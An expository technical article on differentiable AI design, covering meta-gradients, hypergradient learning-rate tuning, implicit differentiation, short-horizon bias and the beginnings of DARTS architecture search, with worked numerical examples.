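# Differentiable AI design: meta-gradients, architecture search and learned optimizers

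## What it means to take gradients through training

Differentiable AI design uses gradient descent to set design choices in machine learning, such as a model's learning rate, architecture and training data, and the rule that updates its weights. Researchers mostly make these choices by trial and error. Differentiable design instead treats a whole training run as one long calculation, works out how its result would change if a choice changed slightly, and moves the choice in the direction that improves the result. The idea dates from the 1990s or earlier.

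### Weights and hyperparameters

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. The network turns an input into an output, and a loss function scores how wrong the output is. Training lowers the loss on a set of examples, and the standard method is gradient descent: calculate the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, then move all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. With weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, one step is

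$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small batch of examples, and optimizers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients.

*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) defines hyperparameters as variables that configure a learning algorithm and that the algorithm itself does not adjust. When gradient descent trains the weights, these include the learning rate $\eta$, the batch size and the number of layers. Their values can decide a comparison between methods. The monograph recounts that Yogatama and colleagues tuned seven hyperparameters of plain logistic regression and reached 91.56% accuracy at judging the sentiment of Amazon electronics reviews, while two convolutional networks reached 91.58% and 92.22%. It also describes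 an automatic hyperparameter search that raised the win rate of the Go program AlphaGo from 50% to 66.5% in self-play.

The usual way to find good hyperparameter values is to try some. In *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026), for example, a small grid crosses three batch sizes with three learning rates for each of four models, giving 36 combinations. Each additional hyperparameter multiplies the number of combinations. For large language models, even a few full-scale trial runs are too expensive, so developers search on small models and extrapolate. This search is expensive too. According to *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search* (2026), Li and colleagues trained over 3,700 language models, using nearly one million GPU hours, to fit a law for just the learning rate and batch size,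 and such laws go out of date with new architectures.

The fitted laws also do not agree closely. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) gives a predicted learning rate of $5.1 \times 10^{-4}$, while the formula published for another model, Laguna, gives about $3.2 \times 10^{-4}$ after a rough correction for a different schedule. These laws also cover only two settings. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) point out that a pool of $n$ candidate examples allows $2^n$ different training sets, and a search over standard options covers almost none of them.

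### The inner loop and the outer loop

Ordinary training, the sequence of steps that update the model's weights, is the inner loop. The outer loop changes how the inner loop is set up, based on how well the trained model performs. The numbers that the outer loop adjusts are meta-parameters, denoted $z$. A meta-parameter can be an ordinary hyperparameter, the importance of one training example, or a weight inside a learned optimizer, a small neural network that computes weight updates in place of a hand-written rule such as Adam.

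The two loops together make a nested problem:

$$\min_z \; V(\theta^*(z)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(z) = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta, z).$$

$L$ is the training loss and $V$ is the outer loss, usually measured on held-out validation examples. Mathematicians call this bilevel optimization because the outer loss depends on the solution of an inner minimization. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) treats everyday practice as the special case in which a person minimizes $V$ over $z$ by hand.

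A single minimization over $\theta$ and $z$ together would not work, as Franceschi and colleagues show with an example. Many hyperparameters restrain the model, for instance by penalizing large weights. If an optimizer can change the strength of the penalty as well as the weights, it will push the strength to the lowest permitted value whatever the data, which removes the restraint. Scoring $z$ on separate validation data only partly prevents this, because an outer loop that uses the same validation set often enough can overfit to it too, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

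Training a neural network does not solve the inner problem exactly. It stops after $T$ steps, so $\theta_T(z)$ replaces $\theta^*(z)$, and $T$ is the horizon, the number of inner steps over which the effect of $z$ is counted. If $L$ has a single minimum, every learning rate that converges reaches the same $\theta^*$, so the exact solution does not depend on the learning rate. The learning rate matters only because training is finite. For the same reason, implicit differentiation, which takes derivatives at the inner solution regardless of the path there, cannot directly supply a derivative with respect to the learning rate.

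### Why gradients are cheap for weights

One way to get the derivatives of a loss with respect to $n$ weights is to nudge the weights one at a time and record how the loss changes, which takes $n+1$ evaluations of the loss. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation, known in machine learning as backpropagation, gets them all in one backward pass. A computer evaluates the loss as a chain of elementary operations, each with a known derivative. It runs the chain forward and stores the intermediate values, then works back from the loss, multiplying derivatives by the chain rule and visiting each operation once, however many weights feed into it. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), the full gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the loss itself, and typically two to three times. That factor does not depend on $n$. The review *Differentiable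 Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces this observation, later named the cheap gradient principle, to Phil Wolfe in 1982. This is why gradient descent can train billions of weights at once, and researchers would like the outer loop to have the same property.

### Differentiating the training run

Training is itself a computer program, so in principle the same technique applies to it. Let $s_t$ be the state of training at step $t$, meaning the weights plus whatever else the optimizer carries along, such as momentum. Engstrom and colleagues write one training step as

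$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, z).$$

The meta-gradient is the derivative of the final outer loss $V(s_T)$ with respect to $z$. (Some papers write "metagradient", and for a hyperparameter such as the learning rate the usual word is "hypergradient".) A change in $z$ affects $s_{t+1}$ directly, since $z$ appears in $h_t$, and also indirectly, since it has already altered $s_t$. The chain rule adds the two effects:

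$$\frac{ds_{t+1}}{dz} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{ds_t}{dz} + \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial z}.$$

Start from $s_0$, which does not depend on $z$ unless $z$ includes the initial weights, substitute each line into the next, and multiply the last by $\partial V/\partial s_T$. The result is a sum with one term for each training step:

$$\frac{dV}{dz} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \frac{\partial h_{t-1}(s_{t-1}, z)}{\partial z}, \qquad A_T = \frac{\partial V}{\partial s_T}, \qquad A_t = A_{t+1}\,\frac{\partial h_t(s_t, z)}{\partial s_t}.$$

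In each term, the second factor is the immediate effect of $z$ on the $t$-th update, and $A_t$ is the sensitivity of the final loss to the state that this update produced. The recurrence for $A_t$ runs backwards from the end of training. This procedure is called unrolling, and it treats a sequence of training steps as one long computation that can be differentiated. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) gives the same kind of sum for learned optimizers, with the optimizer's weights as $z$.

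The training step $h_t$ already contains a gradient of $L$, so differentiating it brings in second derivatives. For plain gradient descent, $\partial h_t/\partial s_t$ equals $I - \eta \nabla^2 L$, and the matrix $\nabla^2 L$ has $n^2$ entries, too many to store for a large model. But the backward recurrence only requires the product of this matrix with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute efficiently without forming the matrix.

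### Memory, truncation and relaxation

Memory is the harder constraint. The backward pass needs the training states in reverse order, so the computer must store or recompute them. The naive method saves the intermediate result of every operation in every step. Engstrom and colleagues report that this would take terabytes even for a toy classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Saving only the state at each step takes less memory, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a model with a billion 32-bit weights, the state, including Adam's two running averages, is 12 gigabytes, so saving it for 1,000 steps takes 12 terabytes.

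Checkpointing saves memory by repeating some of the computation. The program saves a state about every $\sqrt{T}$ steps and, when the backward pass needs the states in between, reruns training from the nearest saved one. According to Franceschi and colleagues, this reduces memory from order $TW$ to order $W\sqrt{T}$, where $W$ is the number of weights, and requires roughly a second forward run. For the billion-weight model, this means holding some 64 states at a time instead of 1,000, which still takes close to 800 gigabytes. If $z$ is a single number, the program can avoid this storage by carrying $ds_t/dz$ forward alongside training, using the chain-rule equation above, and discarding each old state. The work then grows with the number of meta-parameters, which backpropagation avoids.

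Kemaev and colleagues reduced a different part of the memory use, the intermediate values within a single inner step. By reordering the computation of the second derivatives, they cut this part by about 75% in four fifths of the configurations they tried, and by more than 90% in the best one. The saved states still accumulate with $T$. The main sweep used language models of 57 to 306 million weights and horizons of two, four and eight steps, which gives some sense of a typical horizon in 2025.

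Most work has therefore relied on truncation, which means differentiating through only a short stretch of training. One can run the backward pass through a fixed number of final steps, or score $z$ after a few inner steps, update it, and let training continue. Both approaches omit terms from the sum, which biases the estimate. The bias can favour choices that help early in training over choices that give better results by the end, a problem known as short-horizon bias.

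A second obstacle has nothing to do with memory. A derivative exists only if $z$ can vary continuously, and many design decisions are discrete: a layer is present or absent, an example is in the training set or out of it. Relaxation replaces a discrete choice by continuous weights. Take a choice between two kinds of penalty, which lead to final losses $f(0)$ and $f(1)$. Franceschi and colleagues let $p$ be the probability of picking the second and minimize the expected loss

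$$g(p) = p\,f(1) + (1-p)\,f(0).$$

This is linear in $p$, so its lowest point lies at one end, and minimizing $g$ gives the same answer as the original choice. The relaxation alone saves no computation, since $g$ still requires both losses, and $m$ yes-or-no decisions would require $2^m$ of them. It saves computation when a single training run can replace the average, for example by using a blend of the options that the meta-gradient adjusts. Engstrom and colleagues relax the choice of training data in this way, with an importance weight on each example. At the end, someone has to turn the blend back into a decision, and options that train well as a blend may not do so individually.

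### A worked example

The whole calculation fits on a few lines for a model with one weight and the loss $L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ is the curvature. The gradient is $a\theta$, so each step of gradient descent multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta a$. After $T$ steps

$$\theta_T = (1-\eta a)^T\,\theta_0, \qquad L_T = \tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,(1-\eta a)^{2T}\,\theta_0^2.$$

Let the meta-parameter be the learning rate and, for simplicity, let $L_T$ serve as the outer loss. Then

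$$\frac{dL_T}{d\eta} = -T\,a^2\,(1-\eta a)^{2T-1}\,\theta_0^2.$$

The unrolled sum gives the same result. The immediate effect of $\eta$ on update $t$ is $-a\theta_{t-1}$, and the sensitivity $A_t$ is $a\theta_T(1-\eta a)^{T-t}$. Their product is $-a^2(1-\eta a)^{2T-1}\theta_0^2$, which does not depend on $t$, so all $T$ steps contribute equally.

With $a = \theta_0 = 1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the derivative is $-0.9$ for $T = 1$ and about $-1.35$ for $T = 10$. The negative sign means that a slightly larger learning rate would have given a lower final loss, so a gradient step in the outer loop raises $\eta$. Raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.11 lowers the loss after ten steps by 0.0122, close to the 0.0135 estimated from the derivative. At $\eta = 1.5$ each update overshoots the minimum, the derivative for $T = 1$ is $+0.5$, and the outer loop lowers $\eta$. The best value is $\eta = 1$, which reaches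 the minimum in one step. Starting from 0.1 with $T = 10$ and an outer step size of 0.5, a single outer update moves $\eta$ to about 0.78, where the final loss is below $10^{-12}$.

If we truncate the backward pass in this example to the last of the ten steps, the estimate is $-0.135$, which has the right sign but is a tenth of the true size. Only the size is wrong because the ten terms are equal. In a real network, early and late terms can have opposite signs, so truncation can also get the sign wrong.

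Even in this tiny problem, the derivative can vanish or explode over long horizons. At $\eta = 0.1$ it grows in magnitude to about $-1.94$ at $T = 5$, then shrinks to roughly $-8 \times 10^{-8}$ at $T = 100$. Above $\eta = 2$ it explodes. Behaviour like this later led some researchers to use evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient from random perturbations without backpropagation. *Guarantees for Tuning the Step Size using a Learning-to-Learn Approach* (2020) proves that, for the many-weight version of this loss, the gradient with respect to $\eta$ can vanish or explode even though the final loss has no bad local optimum in $\eta$.

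For a single learning rate, a handful of trial runs would work as well. Meta-gradients are mainly useful when $z$ is large, because one forward and one backward sweep through training give the derivative for every entry of $z$, whether $z$ holds one number or a weight for each of a million examples. In that respect, the cheap gradient principle still holds in the outer loop. However, a weight update takes a small multiple of the compute for one loss evaluation on one batch, while a full meta-gradient takes a small multiple of the compute for an entire training run, plus the memory to go back through it. The meta-gradient may also be too biased or unstable to follow. Whether gradient descent can improve design decisions as efficiently as it improves weights bears on the complexity brake, the idea that progress slows as systems become harder to understand.

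## Learning rates tuned by their own gradients

Researchers have adjusted learning rates by gradient descent since at least 1992. Sutton (1992), in *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*, introduced IDBD (Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta), an algorithm that gives each input of a simple linear model its own learning rate. Sutton derived it as gradient descent on those rates and showed that it finds the optimal rates on certain tasks where the correct answer changes over time. Bengio (2000), in *Gradient-Based Optimization of Hyperparameters*, computed the gradient of a model selection criterion, such as the error on held-out data, with respect to several hyperparameters. IDBD changes the rates while the model is learning, whereas Bengio's general formula applies once training has reached a minimum. Later researchers also differentiated through complete training runs.

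### The online rule

A single training run supplies enough information to adjust its own learning rate at every step. Write $g_t$ for the gradient $\nabla L(\theta_t)$. The last update was $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_{t-1}$, so if we hold $\theta_{t-1}$ fixed, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL(\theta_t)}{d\eta} = g_t \cdot \frac{d\theta_t}{d\eta} = -\,g_t \cdot g_{t-1}.$$

The hypergradient is minus the dot product of two successive gradients. Gradient descent on $\eta$, with a step size $\beta$ of its own, therefore gives

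$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t + \beta\, g_t \cdot g_{t-1}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_{t+1}\, g_t.$$

If successive gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the rate rises, because a longer step would have lowered the loss further. If they point in opposing directions, the last step overshot and the rate falls. In the one-weight example with $a = \theta_0 = 1$, a rate of 0.1 produces gradients of 1 and 0.9, so the hypergradient is $-0.9$ and, with $\beta = 0.1$, the rate rises to 0.19. A rate of 1.5 produces gradients of 1 and $-0.5$, so the rate falls to 1.45. The unrolled sum gave the same two derivatives for $T = 1$ because the online rule is that sum with a horizon of one step.

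Baydin, Martínez Rubio and colleagues (2017), in *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, gave the method its name. They had rediscovered it: Almeida and colleagues published the same procedure in 1998, when Adam and the other modern optimizers did not yet exist. The derivative strictly concerns the rate of the previous step, so the rule assumes that the best rate changes little from one step to the next. It requires one dot product per step and enough memory for one extra gradient. Baydin and colleagues also give a multiplicative version,

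$$\eta_{t+1} = \eta_t\,(1 + \beta \cos\varphi_t),$$

where $\varphi_t$ is the angle between the two gradients. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves this version unchanged. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value in their example, the rate changes by at most 2% per step.

They tested the rule with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each gradient on a random batch of examples. The tasks were logistic regression and a small network on MNIST, and VGG, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. In the main comparison every run started from a rate of 0.001. Under plain SGD the rule raised the rate to about 0.05 on logistic regression and 0.025 on VGG, then lowered it towards zero. Validation loss on VGG was much lower than at a fixed 0.001, but this overstates the rule's benefit because 0.001 was evidently far too low for SGD. The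 starting rate suited Adam better, and the rule raised it by at most 17% on logistic regression and 0.2% on VGG. On VGG with Adam, the rule lowered the training loss but left the validation loss unchanged.

The user must choose $\beta$ as well as a starting rate. In a grid search on logistic regression, Baydin and colleagues found that the starting rate mattered little once $\beta$ had a good value. But they used a $\beta$ of $10^{-3}$ for SGD and $10^{-7}$ or $10^{-8}$ for Adam, so one value does not suit every optimizer. They suggested that $\beta$ could be tuned by its own hypergradient, but left this for later work. Reinforcement learning researchers have similarly tuned discount factors online, which set how much later rewards count.

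### Reversing a training run

The online rule ignores a learning rate's effects beyond the next step. Two years earlier, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, had computed the full effect by backpropagating through an entire training run. Instead of storing the run's intermediate states, they reconstructed them by running training backwards from the final weights.

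Momentum makes this possible. In SGD with momentum the optimizer carries a velocity $v$, a decaying average of past gradients, and moves the weights along it:

$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\, g_t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta_t v_{t+1}.$$

To undo a step, the program first subtracts $\eta_t v_{t+1}$ from $\theta_{t+1}$, which gives $\theta_t$. It evaluates the gradient $g_t$ there and then solves the first equation for the old velocity:

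$$v_t = \frac{v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)\,g_t}{\gamma}.$$

Plain gradient descent has no such shortcut, because undoing a step would require the gradient at $\theta_t$ before the program knows $\theta_t$.

On a real computer, the reversal fails unless the program saves some additional information. Each multiplication by $\gamma$ loses the lowest digits of the velocity, and repeated division by $\gamma$ during the reversal magnifies the error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, division alone magnifies an error about 38,000 times over 100 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues keep the lost digits by representing the velocity as an integer and $\gamma$ as a ratio of integers, and packing the remainder of each division into a buffer. This takes $\log_2(1/\gamma)$ bits per weight per step on average. For $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 0.15 bits, about 200 times less than saving a 32-bit number. The buffer still grows with the length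 of the run. For a billion weights and 1,000 steps, it would take about 19 gigabytes, compared with 4 terabytes for saving the weights at every step.

One backward pass then gives the derivative with respect to every continuous setting of the training run. Maclaurin and colleagues say that gradient-free search is practical for at most 10 to 20 hyperparameters. They optimized 800 learning rates together for a small four-layer network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, with separate rates for the weights and biases of each layer at each of 100 training steps. Each outer update needed a fresh 100-step run, and they typically made 50 updates. In the resulting schedule, the top layer takes large steps early, the first layer takes them later, and all layers slow down over the last ten steps. In other experiments they tuned the initial scale of the weights in each layer, a separate penalty for each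 of the 7,840 weights of a logistic regression, and the pixels of a ten-image training set. They present these as proofs of concept, and the experiments are too small to show whether such detailed schedules would be worth the extra computation in a large model.

High learning rates also make the gradient unreliable. Training becomes chaotic, meaning that a tiny change in the rate can greatly change the final weights. The derivative then reflects local jumps in the final loss instead of its general trend. Maclaurin and colleagues saw this in a network with two hidden layers after only 50 training steps. They worked around it by starting with small learning rates and stopping the outer loop when the meta-gradient began to grow.

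*Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) gives two alternatives to reversal for computing these gradients: a backward procedure that does not require reversible training, and a forward procedure that can update hyperparameters while training continues. Engstrom and colleagues have since used metagradients from complete runs to find a learning-rate schedule.

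### Differentiating at the minimum

The memory problem disappears if the derivative depends only on the point where training ends. Suppose that training has converged, so that the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero at $\theta^*$. That must remain true when $z$ changes slightly and the minimum moves. Differentiating the condition $\nabla_\theta L(\theta^*(z), z) = 0$ with respect to $z$ gives

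$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dz} + \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z} = 0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ with respect to the weights. Solving for $d\theta^*/dz$ and applying the chain rule to the outer loss gives

$$\frac{dV}{dz} = \frac{\partial V}{\partial z} - \frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta}\, H^{-1}\, \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta\,\partial z}.$$

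The first term is often zero. The strength of a penalty on large weights, for example, affects the validation loss only through the weights.

Suppose the training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2 + \tfrac12 z\theta^2$, where $z$ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. Its minimum is at $\theta^* = 1/(1+z)$. Since $H = 1+z$ and the mixed derivative is $\theta^*$, the formula gives $d\theta^*/dz = -1/(1+z)^2$, the same as differentiating $\theta^*$ directly. At $z=1$ this derivative is $-0.25$, so raising $z$ to 1.1 should lower the weight from 0.5 to about 0.475. The exact value is 0.476.

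Bengio had derived such a formula in 2000, but inverting a Hessian takes on the order of $n^3$ operations for $n$ weights, which is hopeless for a neural network. Lorraine, Vicol and Duvenaud (2019), in *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation*, replaced the inverse with the first $k$ terms of a series:

$$H^{-1} \approx \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} (I - \eta H)^j.$$

This is the matrix form of the geometric series. It converges if all curvatures are positive and $\eta$ is small enough, and it requires only products of $H$ with vectors. Lorraine and colleagues prove that the first $k$ terms correspond to unrolling $k$ steps of gradient descent from the minimum. The weights do not move at the minimum, so only one copy needs to be stored and memory does not grow with $k$.

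A short series is accurate only where the loss curves sharply. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 20 terms, the approximation is 0.494 in a direction of curvature 2, where the true inverse is 0.5, but 1.98 in a direction of curvature 0.01, where the true inverse is 100. The method also assumes that training has converged to a point where $H$ has an inverse, but Lorraine and colleagues alternate several weight updates with one hyperparameter update, so the weights are only near a minimum. Implicit differentiation also cannot directly tune the learning rate, because changing the learning rate does not move the minimum.

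Their experiments therefore tune regularization and data. The main comparison used an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, trained to predict text from the Penn Treebank and scored by perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. Tuning seven regularization settings by hypergradient gave a test perplexity of 66.40 in 18,500 seconds. Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one, reached 69.29 in 100,000 seconds, and random search reached 81.46 in the same time. Part of this lead came from the hypergradient run's better starting values, which gave 71.91 without tuning. Expanding the seven settings to 1,691,951, with separate ones for individual units and weights, improved the result only to 66.14.

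Tuning large numbers of hyperparameters helped more in an image experiment. Lorraine and colleagues trained a network to distort CIFAR-10 training images in useful ways, treating its 6,659 weights as hyperparameters. Test accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% with three terms of the series. Unrolling three steps gave 94.7% but used more memory.

They also showed that such an outer loop overfits easily. With 50 training and 50 validation images, they gave every weight of the image classifier AlexNet its own penalty, more than 50 million in all. The classifier reached 100% accuracy on the validation images but did much worse on the test set. Tuning this many settings requires a validation set larger than the usual 10% of the data, followed by retraining on all the data with the final settings.

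### Short-horizon bias

Unrolling a full run is expensive, so researchers have usually judged learning rates over a short horizon. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, showed that this leads to rates that are far too small. They analysed a noisy quadratic, a loss whose minimum shifts at random from step to step as it would with changing batches:

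$$\hat L(\theta) = \tfrac12 \sum_i h_i\,(\theta_i - c_i)^2.$$

Here $h_i$ is the curvature for weight $i$, and $c_i$ is a fresh random number at every step, with variance $\sigma_i^2$ and, for simplicity, mean zero. Let $m_i$ be the expected value of $\theta_i^2$. One step of SGD changes it to

$$(1-\eta h_i)^2\, m_i + (\eta h_i)^2\, \sigma_i^2.$$

The first term is progress towards the minimum and the second is disturbance from the noise. A higher learning rate increases both, but how fast each grows depends on the curvature.

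Two weights are enough to show the consequence. Let the first have curvature 1 and noise variance 1, and let it start at its minimum. Let the second have curvature 0.01 and no noise, and let it start at 10. The expected loss, measured from the lowest possible value, is 0.5 at the start. It then develops as follows for three choices of learning rate:

| Learning rate | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 1,000 steps |
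|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.412 |
| 0.175 throughout | 0.514 | 0.530 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 for 950 steps, then falling from 1/4 to 1/53 | 0.620 | 0.619 | 0.009 |

After one step or ten, the smallest rate looks best and the others seem to do harm, but after 1,000 steps the order is reversed. The best constant rate is about 0.01 for a horizon of one step, 0.012 for ten steps and 0.175 for a thousand. A high rate immediately shakes the first weight away from its minimum. It also helps by moving the second weight along a nearly flat slope, but this benefit takes hundreds of steps to build up. The first weight settles within a few dozen steps once the rate falls, so the best of the three schedules keeps the rate high for most of the run and lowers it at the end.

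The online hypergradient rule goes wrong in the same way here. At the start, the expected dot product of successive gradients is about $0.01 - \eta$, so the rule lowers any learning rate above 0.01.

Wu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and momentum on a noisy problem with 1,000 weights of widely varying curvature. A schedule optimized for the loss after 250 steps ended with an expected loss of 4.25. The best constant settings reached 42.19, and a greedy schedule, which chooses the best values for the next step each time, reached 63.86. The optimized schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps before lowering it. When they removed the noise, the greedy schedule matched the optimized one. They also proved that, for SGD without momentum, the greedy learning rate is optimal if curvature and noise are the same in every direction. The greedy schedule's bias therefore depends on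 both noise and uneven curvature, which most neural-network training has.

They then looked for the same effect in real networks, giving the outer loop far more computation than is practical so that any failure would come from the short horizon rather than poor optimization. In the first test they trained a small MNIST network repeatedly and fitted the initial learning rate and an exponent that sets how fast it decays, using horizons of 100, 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 steps. The fitted exponents for the shortest and longest horizons differed by a factor of more than 100, and the shortest horizon produced much faster decay. After 20,000 steps, the schedule fitted to 100 steps had a training loss over a thousand times higher than the one fitted to all 20,000. The gap in classification error was smaller, though the network was still clearly undertrained.

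The second test adapted the learning rate and momentum during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a five-step lookahead. The outer loop quickly cut the learning rate to a very small value regardless of its initial setting, and training fell behind a run with a hand-tuned constant rate. Using the same batch for all five lookahead steps removed the noise from the lookahead but pushed the learning rate so high that training became unstable.

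These findings cast some doubt on the encouraging results of Baydin and colleagues, who attributed the rise and later fall of their learning rates to automatic adaptation. Short-horizon bias would also make the rates fall towards zero. The very small $\beta$ that Baydin and colleagues used may have protected them by letting Adam's rate change only slowly. Wu and colleagues observed that a weak outer loop can get stuck at settings that happen to work well, but warned against relying on this because a better outer optimizer would then make training worse. They thought larger batches or updates that even out the curvature might reduce the bias, but tested neither on a neural network.

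### Convergence proofs and current practice

In *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent*, Chu, Gao and colleagues (2025) give what they describe as the first rigorous convergence analysis of the online rule, for smooth convex functions with exact gradients. Their version can learn a separate rate for each weight, or a full matrix of rates, and they prove that over a long run it does about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight.

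Chu and colleagues' analysis also explains a known instability, in which the loss on a simple quadratic can climb as high as $10^{30}$ before it falls. Most users would stop the run long before that. They attribute the climb to a warm-up period, when the rule has not yet found good rates and its early mistakes outweigh its progress. They propose skipping any weight update that would raise the loss while still updating the rates, which prevents the explosion but does not shorten the warm-up. Adjusting the rates with AdaGrad, an optimizer that scales its steps by past gradients, makes the warm-up shorter.

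With these changes and a learned momentum, their method solved 32 of 33 support vector machine problems and 21 of 33 logistic regression problems within 1,000 gradient evaluations. Adam solved 26 and 11, respectively, and L-BFGS, a standard method that estimates curvature from recent gradients, solved 31 and 18 with the largest memory they tried. Chu and colleagues chose the two outer step sizes from a grid of 20 combinations, so the method did not eliminate manual search. The problems were also free of noise, and Wu and colleagues found no short-horizon bias on a quadratic without noise. Rejecting steps that raise the loss is harder when the loss is measured on one noisy batch at a time. Chu and colleagues name noisy gradients and nonconvex functions, the conditions of neural-network training, as the next problem for the theory.

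Published work on language models still relies on sweeps and scaling rules to set learning rates. Adam is the de facto choice in most pre-training, according to *GradPower* (2025), which tests models of 66 million to 2 billion weights under two standard hand-designed schedules. One lowers the rate along a cosine curve, and the other raises it, holds it constant and then lowers it. The tuning tables in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) for models of 210 million weights list at most three learning rates per optimizer, such as 0.0001, 0.0005 and 0.001 for Lion. Even research on adaptive step sizes uses sweeps. *FlexGrad* (2026) introduces an adaptive step-size optimizer and compares it with AdamW, a variant of Adam, on a model with a billion weights and about 20 billion tokens of text. The researchers tuned the learning rate and two other settings for each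 optimizer on a logarithmic grid, after which both optimizers reached essentially the same loss.

At larger scale, developers extrapolate learning rates from small models, as with the fitted law in the AliceAI report. Research on how learning rates scale continued in 2026 with *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*. Developers of the largest models may have unpublished methods, but there is no public sign that they use hypergradients to set the learning rate in their main training runs. A sweep over one number takes little compute, and it lets developers compare rates by the loss at the end of training, which the online rule cannot do.

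## DARTS: choosing a network architecture by gradient descent

A network's architecture is a set of discrete choices about which operations to use and how to connect them, so gradient descent can optimize it only if those choices are relaxed into continuous ones. *DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018), short for differentiable architecture search, runs every candidate operation at once, gives each one a continuous weight, and trains those weights by gradient descent. The search takes a few GPU-days, while some earlier searches took thousands. It also fails often, and much of the later research is about why.

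### Architecture search before DARTS

Early methods for neural architecture search treated training as a black box. In the reinforcement learning version, a controller network proposes an architecture, a program trains it, and the resulting accuracy serves as the controller's reward. In the evolutionary version, a program keeps a population of architectures and repeatedly copies good ones with small random changes. Both methods have to train a great many networks. Liu and colleagues report that the search took 2,000 GPU-days for NASNet, which came from reinforcement learning, and 3,150 for AmoebaNet, which came from evolution. That is more than five years on a single GPU for NASNet and more than eight for AmoebaNet.

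ENAS, a reinforcement learning method that appeared in 2018 shortly before DARTS, reduced the compute needed to score architectures. It put all the candidates inside one large network, so that each architecture was a part of that network and reused its weights. No candidate needed separate training during the search, which took half a GPU-day. DARTS also shares weights in this way. Liu and colleagues attribute their reduction in compute to gradient-based optimization, but the short search time of ENAS suggests that weight sharing accounts for much of it.

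### The relaxed cell

DARTS searches for a cell, a small block of operations, and a person decides how to stack copies of the cell into a full network. For images, the cell is a graph with seven nodes, each holding an intermediate version of the image data. Two nodes receive the outputs of the previous two cells, four compute new values, and the last one joins those four together. Each of the four computing nodes takes input from every node before it, which gives $2+3+4+5=14$ edges. The value at a node is the sum of what arrives along its edges:

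$$x^{(j)} = \sum_{i<j} o^{(i,j)}(x^{(i)}).$$

Liu and colleagues considered eight candidate operations for each edge. Four are convolutions, which slide a small set of learned weights across the image. Two are pooling operations, which take the maximum or average of each small neighbourhood. A skip connection passes its input on unchanged, and the zero operation outputs only zeros, which effectively removes the edge.

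The relaxation replaces the choice on each edge by a weighted average of all the candidates:

$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o} p_o\, o(x), \qquad p_o = \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}.$$

The second formula, a softmax, turns any list of numbers $\alpha_o$ into positive weights that add up to one. These numbers are the meta-parameters, which researchers call architecture parameters. DARTS learns one cell for most of the network and another for the two places where the image shrinks, so there are $14 \times 8 \times 2 = 224$ architecture parameters. Liu and colleagues count about $10^{18}$ possible final architectures.

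### One edge with three operations

Suppose an edge has three candidate operations and receives the value 1. The convolution currently outputs 2, the skip connection outputs 1, and average pooling, which also takes in the neighbouring values, outputs 0. All three architecture parameters start at zero, so each operation has weight $\tfrac13$ and the edge outputs $\bar o = 1$. Let the outer loss be $V = \tfrac12(\bar o - 1.4)^2$, so the best output is 1.4 and the current loss is 0.08.

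Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \alpha_o} = p_o\,\bigl(o(x)-\bar o\bigr)\,\frac{\partial V}{\partial \bar o}.$$

An operation gains weight if moving the average towards its output would lower the loss. Here $\partial V/\partial\bar o = -0.4$, and the three derivatives are $-0.133$ for the convolution, 0 for the skip connection and $+0.133$ for pooling. One gradient step of size 1 changes the weights to 0.379, 0.331 and 0.290. The edge now outputs 1.09 and the loss falls to 0.048. With many small steps, the weights settle at about 0.57, 0.26 and 0.17, where the output is 1.4 and the loss is zero.

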